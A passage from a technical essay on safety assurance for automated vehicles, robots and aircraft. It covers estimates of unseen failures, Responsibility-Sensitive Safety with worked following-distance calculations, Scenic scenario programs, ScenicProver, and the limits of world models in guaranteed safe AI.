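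It also assumes fixed categories. If the engineers divide the same 2,000 cases further by weather, time of day and type of road, perhaps 300 categories will occur only once, and the estimate rises to 15 percent. If they use a single category called "hard braking", it falls to zero. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They started with 14 activities, then divided these into 44 and later 78 states by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With the same amount of data, the share of states with too few examples, weighted by how common they were, increased at each step. So the measure of surprise is also relative to a description, much as Hempel and Oppenheim said of emergence.

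*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. The categories need not exist in advance. A developer can count a failure as new if none of the fixes already in place would address it, which is close to what an engineer wants to know. The paper also extends the method to tests that differ from real use in known ways.

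Li and colleagues also address when to stop testing. A team that checks the estimate every day and stops as soon as it looks low will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. They therefore calculate an upper bound that holds at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability. A team could stop when the bound falls below 1 percent and be 95 percent confident that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 1 percent. On records of AI coding agents at work, their bound was tighter than one based on Good–Turing.

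A bound is also safer than the simple estimate when no kind has occurred exactly once, because the estimate is then zero. A cause behind one in 10,000 cases still has an 82 percent chance of being absent from a record of 2,000 cases.

None of these methods counts a surprise that nobody notices. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends tracking how often surprises arrive, and warns that a low rate is reassuring only if "you're really looking". This matters most for unanticipated requirements. If nobody has asked whether sudden braking endangers the truck behind, the fleet's record may list instances of it as successes.

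The estimate also ignores how serious the next surprise will be, and a low probability may be very expensive to reduce. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that discovering enough of the unknown hazards may be economically infeasible if their distribution is heavy-tailed. Suppose 10,000 different causes each account for one case in a million, and so for 1 percent of cases together. After 100,000 cases, the team will have seen about 950 of the causes. If it fixes all of those, the rest will still account for about 0.9 percent of cases.

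## What to assume about other drivers, pedestrians and aircraft

An engineer who models traffic has to decide what other people might do. An adversarial assumption is that they might make any physically possible movement, which can make safety impossible to guarantee. A cooperative assumption is that they will follow rules or make room, but the guarantee then depends on people the engineer does not control.

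### Robots that freeze

A robot that makes adversarial assumptions about people can find no safe way through a crowd. Suppose people stand evenly spaced one meter apart, and each may set off in any direction at 1.5 m/s. Half a second later, each person could be anywhere within 0.75 meters of where they started. No spot on the floor is more than 0.71 meters from the nearest person, so the robot has nowhere safe to go. *Frozone* (2020) calls this the freezing robot problem, in which the collision avoidance software finds that every possible velocity may lead to a collision, and the robot halts or oscillates indefinitely.

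According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot can freeze in a crowd even if it knows everyone's exact path, because it doesn't expect people to make room. People get through crowds by adjusting to each other, as in the example in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) of a pedestrian who slows down to let another pass. A robot that expects this can head for a gap before it opens, but it may be wrong about who will give way. According to the same paper, overconfident predictions can lead to disruptive behavior, so its method allows for uncertainty about where people are going.

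The robot in *Frozone* predicts where pedestrians might block it and steers around that area, without relying on their cooperation. The method is meant for moderately dense crowds, with up to one person per square meter.

Even a robot that stands still is safe only in a limited sense, because a pedestrian could walk into it. Engineers who call it safe are assuming that the pedestrian would be responsible for such a collision.

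### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, apply the idea of responsibility to driving in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. A car in the middle lane of a highway with traffic on all sides has no such action, and it could avoid that situation only by staying parked.

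They also think road testing alone cannot show that a car is safe enough. Showing that a car causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the test would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident. RSS formalizes the duty of care, a legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It has five rules, which amount to the following:

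1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on having the right of way.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause another.

Under the third rule, for example, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the intersection if there is enough distance to do so.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), explains how to express such rules mathematically. Each rule has a condition and a "proper response". The car can check the condition immediately from current positions and speeds. If the condition holds, the car can avoid a collision from then on by carrying out the response. RSS also has the form of a contract, since the proof assumes that other road users obey the five principles and the car must obey them in return.

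### The required gap

For the first rule, the condition is a minimum gap:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at a rate of at most a during that time and then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max. The first two terms are how far the rear car travels before it starts braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

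Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at at least 4 m/s². In the worst case, it covers 10.4 meters while speeding up to 21.5 m/s and another 57.8 meters while braking, for a total of 68.2 meters. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it travels 25 meters before stopping, so the required gap is 43.2 meters. Other assumptions about the front car give very different gaps.

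| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Required gap | Gap in seconds at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 18 m | 0.9 |
| 8 m/s² | 43 m | 2.2 |
| 10 m/s² | 48 m | 2.4 |
| Instant stop | 68 m | 3.4 |

If all cars are 5 meters long, one lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour with the 43-meter gap and about 980 with the 68-meter gap.

The proof first shows that the gap is long enough for one emergency. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates as much as allowed throughout its response time while the front car brakes as hard as allowed. Hasuo compares the two cars' speeds over time and shows that the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, so ruling out a collision at those two moments is enough. This relies on b_min being smaller than b_max.

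The second part of the proof extends the result to a whole journey by induction. The rear car begins at a safe distance. If the distance becomes unsafe, the car brakes after its response time until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off until the distance is safe. The first part rules out a collision during this response, and the same argument applies once the distance is safe again.

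Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. They conclude that no collisions can occur if all road users follow the rules, a result they call "utopia".

A car using RSS calculates the limits for each surrounding vehicle separately and obeys the strictest. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up for a vehicle behind it. If it did, that requirement could conflict with braking for a vehicle in front.

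However, this means RSS handles phantom braking poorly. A car that brakes for no reason at 8 m/s², the hardest braking other drivers are supposed to expect, breaks no rule toward the truck behind it. If the truck is too close and hits the car, the truck driver is responsible under RSS.

### What is reasonably foreseeable

The braking limit b_max is a judgment about other drivers, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set it. IEEE, a professional association for engineers, published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in 2022. Its overview of the standard (IEEE, 2022) defines behavior as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

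The definition sets no minimum rate. Some cars run into stationary trucks, and one could measure how often. Read literally, the standard would then require a following car to allow for a lead car that stops almost on the spot. Hasuo excludes such stops from the RSS proof with a "no comet" assumption, under which nothing like a comet hits the lead car and stops it suddenly. Hitting a stationary truck would also stop the lead car suddenly, and is much more likely than a comet strike.

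For each of several common situations, the IEEE standard lists the movements of other road users that a developer must make assumptions about. When the car is following another, the developer must assume how hard the lead car may brake. If there is also a vehicle behind, the list includes how hard that vehicle may accelerate, the least it will brake, and how quickly its driver responds. This gives developers a reason to include the truck behind the car in their model. But the standard describes both situations as ones where a frontal collision is avoidable and no emergency maneuver is necessary, and it states that its list of situations is not exhaustive.

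In early 2022, IEEE knew of only two regulations that set such limits. A German regulation lets developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives the 48-meter gap in the table. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency maneuver. IEEE (2024) has since published guidance on choosing numerical values. IEEE's working group excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

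One way to choose the values is to measure traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) uses almost three hours of drone recordings from a German university campus with a speed limit of 50 km/h. It takes the most extreme observed value of each quantity as the limit. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by a lead vehicle was about 2.0 m/s².

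This limit would be dangerous. With the same response time, acceleration and braking as before, a car that relied on it could follow another car as closely as about 2.2 meters at 50 km/h. The RSS formula would even allow a gap of zero, but the proof does not apply when the front car brakes more gently than the rear car. Any ordinary car can brake much harder than 2 m/s², but the recordings contain no emergency in which a lead driver had to do so.

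Even without emergencies, the largest value in a sample is a weak limit. If the 328 cases were independent and typical, the next lead vehicle would have a 1 in 329 chance of braking harder than all of them. A car that follows 30 vehicles a day would then encounter one that exceeds the limit about every 11 days.

Other researchers have measured whether drivers keep a safe distance, as the first two RSS rules require. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports that German drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8 percent of the time. In both Germany and China, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) used data from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, and found that over half of drivers always kept a safe distance and most of the others fell only slightly short.

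The violation rate depends on what counts as a safe distance. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* assumes a reaction time of one second and reports many more violations than an earlier study that ignored reaction time. Most violations are harmless, because driving too close leads to a crash only if the driver ahead brakes hard. So engineers cannot use the violation rate directly as a crash rate, but it does show that drivers often break a condition that the "utopia" result depends on.

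### Imposing rules on everyone, or checking one car

Engineers could try to make the condition true by giving every automated vehicle the same rules. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, 2019) argues that self-driving cars could predict each other's behavior with much more certainty if they all followed one behavioral contract. The contract would also help assign blame after an accident.

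*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh et al., 2020) defines such a protocol for cars on a grid of roads with traffic lights. Each car chooses an intended action by applying ten ranked rules. Cars further ahead take their turn first, and cars whose intended moves conflict use tokens to settle who has priority. Every car must also keep a backup plan of braking as hard as possible until it stops, and no car may make a move that would spoil another's backup plan.

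Cai and colleagues prove that cars following this protocol never collide, however heavy the traffic. Their proof that every car makes progress covers only sparse traffic, so even full cooperation does not guarantee that cars in heavy traffic will keep moving.

The proof covers one type of car, and each car must know the positions and intentions of all others within a certain area. It does not cover pedestrians or human drivers, who cannot install the protocol. Phan-Minh expects automated cars to soon share the road with both.

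*Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024) instead uses traffic law as the common contract. In an earlier method, a central program gave each vehicle its own stretch of free road. In this one, each car works out its free space from the traffic rules and what it can see. If every car drives safely within its own space, the whole system is safe. Bozga and Sifakis divide driving into three basic situations (following a road, merging, and crossing a junction) and prove a driving policy safe for each. They also show that a journey made up of these situations is safe if the transitions between them meet certain conditions.

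This is easier to apply to mixed traffic, because human drivers already know the traffic rules. But the proof assumes that other road users in view obey those rules, so it doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light. It also assumes that a separate perception module gives the car a correct map of its surroundings, which is false if a camera misses a cyclist.

In online verification, a car repeatedly calculates, as it drives, every position that others could lawfully reach in the next few seconds. It starts a maneuver only if it can stay clear of all those positions and still reach a safe stop. This imposes no new rules on other vehicles. If another driver visibly breaks an existing rule, the car can stop relying on that rule for that driver and recalculate.

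The weakness is that lawbreaking may become visible very late. Suppose another car is approaching a red light at 15 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². It can still stop in time until it is 14 meters from the line. If its driver hasn't started braking by then, a violation is certain, and a car on the crossing road has less than a second to react before the other car enters the junction.

RSS can serve as the online check. Hasuo recommends letting a complex controller, which may use machine learning, drive as long as an RSS condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response. The safety proof then does not depend on how the complex controller works. However, someone has to derive and prove a rule for each driving situation. Where no rule exists, the complex controller drives without a proven safety guarantee.

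Assumptions can also be easy to miss in a long formal model. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) describes proofs for a similar two-controller design. In its example, a car must cross a lane and stop at a chosen spot on the shoulder. The safe-distance formula allows for hard braking by the car in front, but the environment model sets the acceleration of all three surrounding cars to zero. The guarantee therefore does not cover a driver who sees the car merging and speeds up to close the gap.

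### An aircraft that maneuvers

Researchers have made both kinds of assumption about aircraft. ACAS X is a newer collision avoidance system from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Like TCAS, the system on board both aircraft in the Überlingen collision, it gives pilots instructions to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It is designed to keep aircraft from coming within both 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

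Earlier proofs about ACAS X assumed that the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. The intruder's pilot may interfere with the other aircraft's escape, even without hostile intent. The paper uses a theorem prover to show that, under stated conditions, the pilot with ACAS X always has a maneuver that prevents a collision, whatever the intruder does within set limits.

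A proof that assumes the intruder flies in a straight line does not cover an intruder that starts to climb during the encounter. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute gains 100 feet of vertical separation from a level intruder in 4 seconds, but needs 12 seconds if the intruder is climbing at 1,000 feet per minute. If both climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the separation never increases.

The game limits how quickly the intruder can change its vertical speed, and the aircraft with ACAS X must be able to change its own faster. Cleaveland and colleagues explain that no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more maneuverable aircraft. So a proof of this kind for an airliner would not cover an encounter with an agile drone.

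Another assumption concerns the pilot's own behavior. The FAA assumes that pilots respond to an instruction with a vertical acceleration of at least 0.25 g. One crew at Überlingen broke this assumption by following the air traffic controller instead of its collision-avoidance unit, and no assumption about the intruder, however pessimistic, would compensate for that. For the other crew, this aircraft was the intruder, and the game allows an intruder to descend unexpectedly within the limits.

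The proofs also cover only part of ACAS X. Cleaveland and colleagues prove in which situations a given instruction is safe, but not that the system always picks a safe one. It chooses instructions from a table with more than 29 million regions, which would produce at least half a trillion cases to verify. There is therefore still a reason to stress-test ACAS X in simulation.

Adversarial assumptions are probably more practical for aircraft than for cars because aircraft usually have more room. An aircraft can often turn or climb a little earlier with little downside, but if cars on a highway left enough space for the car ahead to stop instantly, each lane would hold a third fewer cars.

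### Responsibility and hazards

Hasuo argues that manufacturers need to know when they are liable for an accident, and that uncertainty about this is holding back automated driving. Under RSS, the answer is fairly clear, because investigators can check whether a car kept its distance and responded as required. But a hazard can exist even if the car would not be to blame for the resulting accident.

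Under RSS, a car approaching a green light may drive at normal speed and assume that a pedestrian waiting at the red light will stay on the sidewalk. If the car is traveling at 50 km/h and the pedestrian steps out 10 meters ahead, the car cannot stop in time. With a response time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², it needs 19 meters to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 43 km/h. Under RSS, the pedestrian is responsible. Under Leveson and Thomas's definition, the injury is still a loss, and the car's speed near a person who might step out is part of the hazard. RSS also lets a car assume that someone hidden behind a parked car will not jump into the road.

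Sometimes no one is clearly responsible for a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that follows another at a safe distance. The lead car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car, and the following car hits the stationary one. The following driver was allowed to assume that the lead driver was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The lead driver kept too little distance but was not in the collision. The researchers allow this assumption because highway drivers could not otherwise follow each other as closely as they do. At 30 m/s, even a car that brakes at 10 m/s² would need to stay 45 meters behind the lead car to be able to stop for a hidden obstacle.

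Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of RSS into a formal logic of obligations, which distinguishes what an agent ought to do from what it can or will do. They showed that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident, and concluded that RSS needs further refinement.

The fifth rule partly answers these objections because it requires a car to prevent an accident that would be someone else's fault. But it applies only if the car can find an evasive maneuver that breaks none of its basic obligations. To plan one, the car predicts that the other road user will keep accelerating or braking as before, which may be wrong if they are also trying to avoid the crash.

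An engineer also can't predict much about how bad an accident will be from who is responsible for it. Suppose the following car keeps the 43-meter gap from the worked example, and the lead car hits a stationary truck and stops on the spot. The following car again speeds up to 21.5 m/s during its response time. RSS requires it to brake at only 4 m/s², but on a dry road it can brake at 8 m/s² and stop about 4 meters short of the wreck. On a damp road that allows only 5 m/s², it hits the wreck at about 42 km/h. It has obeyed RSS in both cases. To estimate the danger, the engineer would need to know how often lead cars stop like this and how often the road is damp, and the RSS rules include neither figure.

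## Whether an open environment can be described in a probabilistic program

An engineer could try to add to the environment model how often lead cars stop abruptly and how often roads are damp, since both are facts about the environment. In city traffic, this runs into the two problems that Seshia and colleagues warned about: nobody can list all the variables, and over-broad models raise false alarms. They also see a difficulty with modeling human drivers, because the accuracy of a model learned from recordings depends on how much researchers recorded and which features of driving they chose to describe.

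A probability distribution reduces the false alarms. If the model allows a lead car to stop instantly, an ordinary verifier rejects every gap shorter than 52 meters at 90 km/h. If the model also includes how rarely this happens, the verifier can return a small probability of a crash, which the engineer can accept or reject. But the distribution still covers only the variables that the modeler included.

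### A traffic scene as a program

Scenic is a programming language for writing such distributions. In *David vs. Goliath*, Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) explain that a Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes, which are arrangements of objects, and can give each moving object a behavior. Each run draws one scene at random, and a driving simulator such as CARLA plays it out.

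The short program below describes the braking example. It leaves out the lines that load the map and define the braking system.

```
param weather = Discrete({'ClearNoon': 4, 'HardRainNoon': 1})

behavior LeadDriver(sight):
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=25)
    interrupt when withinDistanceToObjsInLane(self, sight):
        take SetBrakeAction(1.0)

ego = new Car with speed 25,
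    with behavior EmergencyBraking()
lead = new Car ahead of ego by Range(20, 60),
    with speed 25,
    with behavior LeadDriver(Range(10, 80))
truck = new Truck ahead of lead by Range(100, 300)

require lead.lane is ego.lane
require truck.lane is ego.lane
```

The weather is clear in four scenes out of five. `ego` is the car under test, and the gap to the lead car is anywhere from 20 to 60 meters, with every value equally likely. The lead driver follows the lane until the stationary truck is within a distance chosen at random between 10 and 80 meters, then brakes fully. The `require` lines discard any scene in which the vehicles are not all in one lane. Scenic also has softer constraints, such as the rule in *VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026) that another vehicle must be within 15 meters in at least 80 percent of scenes.

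The numbers in the program determine how often the lead car hits the truck. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 39 meters to stop, so it hits the truck whenever its driver reacts less than 39 meters away. This happens in about 42 percent of scenes if the reaction distance ranges from 10 to 80 meters, and in about 9 percent if it ranges from 35 to 80 meters. Both programs run equally well, and neither range comes from measurements of real drivers.

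The simulator is also part of the environment model, because it computes what happens after the first moment. If rain in the simulator changes only the camera images and not the tires' grip, no weather setting in the program will produce the 75-meter stopping distance we calculated for a damp road.

Engineers also write these programs for different purposes. Ito and Azumi tested a self-driving system at an intersection with blind corners. When they placed other road users anywhere along the approach, 10 of 25 runs ended in a collision or came close to one. The count rose to 20 of 25 when they placed the road users near the intersection and released them as the test car arrived. The constrained program is better for finding dangerous encounters, but an engineer can't use its results to estimate how often they happen on a real street.

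### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, first posted in November 2025 and since revised) adds contracts to Scenic. Engineers divide the machine into components, which may be readable code or black boxes, and write a contract for each. Scenic and the simulator supply everything else. For each contract, engineers can provide a computer-checked proof, simulated tests, or an assumption, such as a sensor manufacturer's specification.

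Each piece of evidence yields a lower bound p on the probability that the contract holds and a confidence c in that bound. A confidence of 99.9 percent means that the method would give a correct bound at least 999 times in 1,000. A valid proof has p = 1. To combine two contracts, the tool uses

p = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and c = c₁ × c₂.

The formula for p adds up the components' worst-case failure rates. If one component fails in at most 4 percent of runs and another in at most 1 percent, then at most 5 percent of runs include a failure, however the two components' failures are correlated. The formula for c requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent.

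Another rule reduces the number of simulations needed. If engineers have proved that a contract holds under certain conditions, such as dry weather, and the program can check from the opening scene whether they apply, every scene that meets them counts as a success without a simulation. All the computing time can then go to the other scenes.

Vin and colleagues tried this on automatic emergency braking. Their car measures the distance to the lead car with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. They assume the radar is accurate to 0.1 meters if the lead car is at least 1.8 meters wide, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be too, whatever the camera's reading. This reasoning covered 35 percent of the scenes, and they simulated the other 65 percent for eight hours.

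Vin and colleagues found that perception works in at least 95.59 percent of cases. They assumed that the brakes work in at least 99 percent, so the whole car works in at least 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59 percent, with 99.8 percent confidence. Eight hours of testing without the sensor guarantees gave 91.55 percent. They describe this baseline as a test of the whole system, but their appendix shows that it also combines simulated tests of perception with the assumed 99 percent for the brakes. The 3-percentage-point improvement therefore comes entirely from the sensor guarantees.

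Those guarantees may not hold even in the simulator. In the comparison run, perception exceeded its error limit in 6.1 percent of the simulated drives. In the other run, it exceeded the limit in 5.4 percent of the drives outside the guaranteed conditions. Those drives make up about two-thirds of the total, so they account for only about 3.6 of the 6.1 percentage points, and the difference is too large to be chance. Unless the two runs differed in some other way, the simulated sensors must have missed their guaranteed accuracy in roughly 7 percent of the drives where the analysis assumed they never would.

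The contract for the whole car is also narrower than "no collision". It assumes that the lead car never brakes harder than the following car can, and a run that breaks this assumption counts as a success. If the lead car hits a truck and stops on the spot, the run is a success even if the following car then hits it. Besides the score, an engineer would need the probability that the assumption holds.

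In the second study, a simulated drone flies along a wall in the wind and must stay at least 1 meter from the wall and the floor. The researchers again assumed accurate sensors under certain conditions, here good satellite reception and light wind, and made a similar assumption about how well the drone follows commands. All these conditions held in 53 percent of the scenes. After eight hours, the bound was 99.81 percent, compared with 99.61 percent for testing alone, both at 99.9 percent confidence.

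The drone never failed in either analysis. The lower bound rests on 1,752 successful simulations, and the higher one on 1,738 successful simulations plus 1,980 scenes that needed no simulation. The bounds differ because the researchers could count more successes for the higher one, not because the drone was any safer.

Vin and colleagues state in a footnote that their test results are sound for the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The drone's 99.81 percent therefore applies to a program and a simulator. For a real drone, it is a prediction that holds only as far as the simulated wind, sensors and motors resemble the real ones.

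### Joining one road section to the next

ScenicProver divides up the machine, whereas *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) divides up the environment. Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a system satisfies a property by running the system many times and measuring the share of runs that satisfy it. Pomalapally and colleagues simulate a car separately on a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve. They then estimate how it would do on a longer route made of these sections, without simulating the route.

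The difficulty is that a car enters each section in the state in which it left the last one. Weighting the runs accounts for this. If cars leave the straight road at 15 m/s twice as often as the simulated intersection runs begin at that speed, those intersection runs count double. This works only if some intersection runs begin at 15 m/s. It also assumes that the car's controller reacts only to the current state, not to anything earlier in the trip.

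They tested the method on seven routes and four properties, such as never stopping more than once, and compared each of the 28 estimates with 1,000 simulations of the full route. The estimated probabilities differed from those from the full simulations by 0.039 on average, and 27 of the 28 were within about 0.08.

The exception was a route with a straight road followed by the other three sections in random order. The full simulations gave a probability of 0.310 that the car would at some point steer sharply for three time steps in a row, but the combined estimate was 0.426, an error of 0.116. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute the error to the joins between sections. The states of cars leaving one section did not overlap enough with the starting states of the next section's simulated runs, so the weighting could not correct the mismatch.

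By separating parts of the environment, the researchers had therefore removed an interaction between them. They knew that speed and heading carry over from one section to the next, and had varied both to reduce the problem. The method does not correct for anything that carries over but is left out of the state, such as brakes still hot from a long descent.

The errors also tended to overstate safety. For the two safety properties on routes with a fixed order, the combined estimate was higher than the full simulation in nine of ten cases. Chance alone can easily produce differences of 0.02 between two sets of 1,000 runs, but several of the differences here were three times as large. An error of a few percentage points is acceptable early in development, where the researchers see the main use for their method, but it would be far too large for estimating a failure rate of one in a million.

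The method saves simulation time by reusing simulations. With 15 minutes for each section, it produced on average 14.6 times as many runs as simulating the full routes for 15 minutes, and its estimates stabilized faster. This advantage disappeared when the researchers divided a single 15-minute budget among the four sections. The method therefore helps little with a single route, but it could save a lot of simulation time across hundreds of routes made from the same few sections.

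### The price of a low failure rate

We can calculate how many simulations it takes to rule out a given failure rate r. If the true rate were r, the chance of n runs without a failure would be (1 − r)ⁿ. For 99.9 percent confidence, this chance must be at most 0.001, so

n ≥ ln(0.001) / ln(1 − r).

The drone simulations took about 16 seconds each, which gives the following times.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed | Time on one machine |
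|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,905 | 1.3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 690,772 | 4 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.9 million | 3.6 years |

A single failure during the runs raises the last number of runs to about 9.2 million. Describing and sampling the scenes adds almost no time. Ito and Azumi found that sampling a scene took less than 0.1 seconds even with 16 other road users, and that running and restarting the simulator took most of the time.

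The 3.6 years shrink to about 32 hours on 1,000 machines, so a company can afford to collect this evidence. However, the team has to repeat the tests after changing the system, unless it has contracts that confine the retesting to the changed component. A proof that covers half of the scenes halves the amount of testing. Reducing it to a hundredth would require a proof that covers 99 percent of the scenes, probably including many of the difficult ones.

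A failure rate of one in a million runs is not especially safe for a car. If each run represents a minute of driving, that rate allows a failure about every 17,000 hours.

### What AI has made cheap

Formal proofs used to be among the most time-consuming parts of such an analysis. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the proofs for the braking car by hand. For the drone, a system of similar complexity, Claude Code, an AI coding agent from Anthropic, wrote the proofs in a few minutes. Nobody has to trust the agent, because ScenicProver uses the contracts to generate the statements to be proved, and a separate program called Lean checks every step. Lean would reject an invalid proof, though the agent could still prove a badly chosen contract.

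AI can also draft the scenes. In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) had language models write Scenic programs from 123 descriptions of traffic situations, mostly drawn from crash data and vehicle regulations. With the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, 76 percent of the programs ran, and each took under four minutes to write. For the best earlier method they tested, the figure was 30 percent with the same model. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what AI can do now.

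A program that runs may still describe the wrong scene. Gao and colleagues had people compare the working programs with the original descriptions, layer by layer. Roads scored 91 percent, but moving objects, which matter most for collisions, scored 58 percent. Counting both kinds of error, overall accuracy was also 58 percent. Lean can automatically reject a faulty proof, but no comparable program checks whether a simulated cyclist behaves as a regulation describes.

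AI has done much less to provide evidence that the distribution matches the world. Suppose a car crashes in one of every ten scenes in which the lead car hits a stationary truck, and in no other scenes. If the program produces such a scene once in 10 million runs, the car has a 93 percent chance of completing all 6.9 million runs without a crash. But if lead cars actually hit stationary trucks in one of every 10,000 drives, the real crash rate is one in 100,000, ten times the limit that the simulations seemed to establish.

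More generally, if the program's probability for every possible set of events is within ε of the true probability, the real failure rate can exceed the simulated one by at most ε. To support a claimed failure rate of one in a million, ε has to be about that small, at least for the events that lead to failures.

Establishing this takes observations. If k independent cases of a rare event have been recorded, the estimate of its frequency has a typical relative error of about 1/√k, or 20 percent for 25 cases. If the event happens once in 10 million km, collecting 25 cases takes about 250 million km of driving. An AI system could search the recordings much faster than people could, but that would not reduce the driving required.

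Another option is to train a neural network on recordings and use it as the simulator. Such world models are improving, but *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish their safety, since errors anywhere from the observations to the updates can lead to unsafe decisions. A model could predict ordinary traffic almost perfectly and still be wrong about lead cars that hit trucks, because such events barely affect its average score.

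### World models in guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI systems in general on models of this kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Seshia, 2024) proposes that such a system should come with a quantitative guarantee, which a verifier derives from a safety specification and a world model. The paper's definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification.

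Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where the assumptions are hidden in the training data, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. A black-box simulator learned from data is at level 1. Probabilistic programs written by language models could reach levels 2 to 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges for these programs.

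The main objection is that the world is too complex to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. For example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, so longer guarantees require more accurate models. With ten steps a second and an error probability of one in a million per step, the guarantee holds with probability at least 96 percent over an hour and 42 percent over a day.

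Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model just makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it leaves out an advantage of road tests, which include influences that nobody listed, such as a pump that restarts a camera. Road tests rarely run long enough to reveal these influences, though. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a million safe miles may stop being good evidence if human drivers become more aggressive around automated cars. That change would also invalidate a world model based on the old traffic.

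Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, defends it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that the model must be sound but need not be exact. A model can put an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value, and a runtime monitor can switch to a backup system if observations contradict the model. In a comment on the essay, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound models would be precise enough to be useful. He adds that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

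The remark about monitoring is unfair when applied to a guarantee that depends on assumptions, because a monitor can check whether those assumptions still hold. The doubt about sound models is harder to answer in traffic, where models that allow for every possible movement lead to very long gaps and make robots freeze.

Ammann accepts much of this. She thinks the approach suits well-understood domains such as electrical grids but is a poor fit for chatbots. She also thinks it is a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out over large numbers. In traffic, the number of drivers who hit stationary trucks each year may be steady enough to model, but whether the driver ahead will brake in time is too unpredictable.

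## Whether simulation search finds interactions that nobody specified

Random sampling is a slow way to learn how a car fails when failures are rare, such as one in a million simulated drives. Engineers can instead have a program search for the traffic, weather and timing that make the car fail. The engineers supply the parts of the environment model, and the program looks for harmful combinations that they may never have considered.

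*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes this search for failures from the related tasks of finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure.

### Turning a requirement into a number

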